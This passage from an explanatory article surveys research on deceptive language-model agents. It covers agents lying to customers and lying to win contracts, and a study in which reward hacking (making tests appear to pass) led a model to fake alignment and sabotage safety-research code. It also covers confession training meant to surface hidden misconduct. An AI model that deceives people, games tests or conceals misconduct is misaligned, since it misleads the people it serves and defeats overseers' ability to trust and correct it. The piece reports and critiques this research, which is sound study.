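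The models lied about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers, but trusting customers detected fewer of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under an incentive, suspicious customers detected 72 percent of the lies and trusting customers detected 32 percent. The customer was also a model, told how readily to check claims, so these figures do not show how often people would detect the lies.

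The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B produce many conversations and fine-tuned it on the ones that earned a reward. One version rewarded the model when the customer got the outcome they were owed. This reduced how often the model lied when it had an incentive to, from 51 to 40 percent. The plausible range for the reduction is 3 to 18 percentage points. Honesty was not part of the reward, but an agent that has learned to pay the refund has less to lie about, just as a child who hasn't peeked has no reason to lie about peeking.

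Rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying (52 percent). This reward had fewer examples to reinforce, because only 10 percent of the original attempts ended the way the company wanted, compared with 49 percent that gave the customer what they were owed. More training might have had an effect, since the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

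In another version, a judge model labelled whether each attempt contained a lie, and the researchers rewarded lying in one group and not lying in the other. Neither reward clearly changed how often the model lied when it had an incentive to. But in the conversations that asked for accuracy, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41 percent to 77 percent after training that rewarded lying, and to 76 percent after training that rewarded not lying. In most areas, a lie counted as successful if the customer did not detect it and did not get what they were owed.

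Strangely, opposite rewards had the same effect. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning on these conversations rather than to the direction of the reward. Chance could also explain part of it, because both increases are measured from the same starting figure. The same untrained model scored 48 percent in a separate round of tests, and the plausible range for each increase runs from 11 to more than 60 points. Four of the training study's 34 comparisons were statistically clear, and about two would be expected by chance.

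How often a model lies and how often its lies succeed are still worth measuring separately. A different training method, which rewarded the customer's outcome, cut the success rate of lies from 48 to 16 percent without a clear change in how often the model lied. Counting lies alone would not have revealed this improvement, nor would it reveal that a model had become better at lying.

### Competing for a client

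Agents can also become more successful at deceiving without any change to the model's weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has two agents bid for a contract. Each has a private description of its real abilities, and the client sees only what the agents say. After a session, an agent reviews it and rewrites its own instructions once.

With no instruction about honesty, the six models won an average of 6 percent of their bids before the rewrite and 37 percent after it, though their abilities were the same. They made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions before the rewrite and 94 percent after. Deception was therefore already common, and competition mostly changed how often the models won.

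Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by refining their lies, but the number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. The agents may have chosen better lies or become better at selling in general. Removing the false claims before the client reads the bids would help separate these explanations. If the rewritten instructions still won more contracts, deception could not be the whole reason.

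The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty as the agents' instructions were rewritten. Strategies from these agents worked less well in new situations than strategies from agents steered towards deception. With Qwen, the honesty-steered strategies won 67 percent of the time in nine new scenarios, and the deception-steered ones won 100 percent. This doesn't show that honesty is a losing strategy, because the agents steered towards honesty were not honest. Two of them made more than five false claims per session, which is more than the agents that received no guidance. The paper attributes this to the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but its measure counts deceptive claims, not rhetorical effort.

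It also calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that other strategies cannot displace once it is common. A single rewrite cannot establish that, because agents would have to compete over many rounds, with clients who remember who misled them.

### Permission to cheat

Training that rewards one kind of cheating can also affect behaviour that nobody rewarded. Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program stop early so that its tests appear to pass.

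The researchers first gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to use them. It also began to misbehave in other tests in ways nobody had trained it to. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still learned to hack, but the hacking led to much less misconduct elsewhere. The researchers suggest that a model associates forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour because the two often appear together in its pretraining text. If the instructions allow hacking, it no longer fits a pattern of rule-breaking.

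Children in the cup game studied by Tan, Ding and Heyman lied less in the game itself when they had permission to lie, while Anthropic's model kept using the tricks it was allowed to use. The children may have remembered a rule against lying or suspected a test. They also heard the permission only once, before a short game, whereas the model received it throughout training, so the permission could affect what the model learned from being rewarded.

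Tan and colleagues did not test whether permission affected the children's honesty outside the game. For a closer comparison, researchers could teach some children to deceive in the cup game with permission and others without it, then see which group lies more about peeking at a toy.

### Rewarding confessions

Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. OpenAI tried a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering a request, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The scorer rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the score of the original answer.

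When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often disclosed this in the report, and training made the reports somewhat more honest. The model has no incentive to hide a shortcut in the report, because it keeps any reward the shortcut earned. This is like promising a child that confessing won't get them punished.

For the same reason, the confession does not by itself discourage the shortcut. It helps developers find misconduct, but only if the model can recognise what it did wrong. If developers then used the confessions to lower the scores of the original answers, the model could once again score higher by leaving misconduct out of its confessions.
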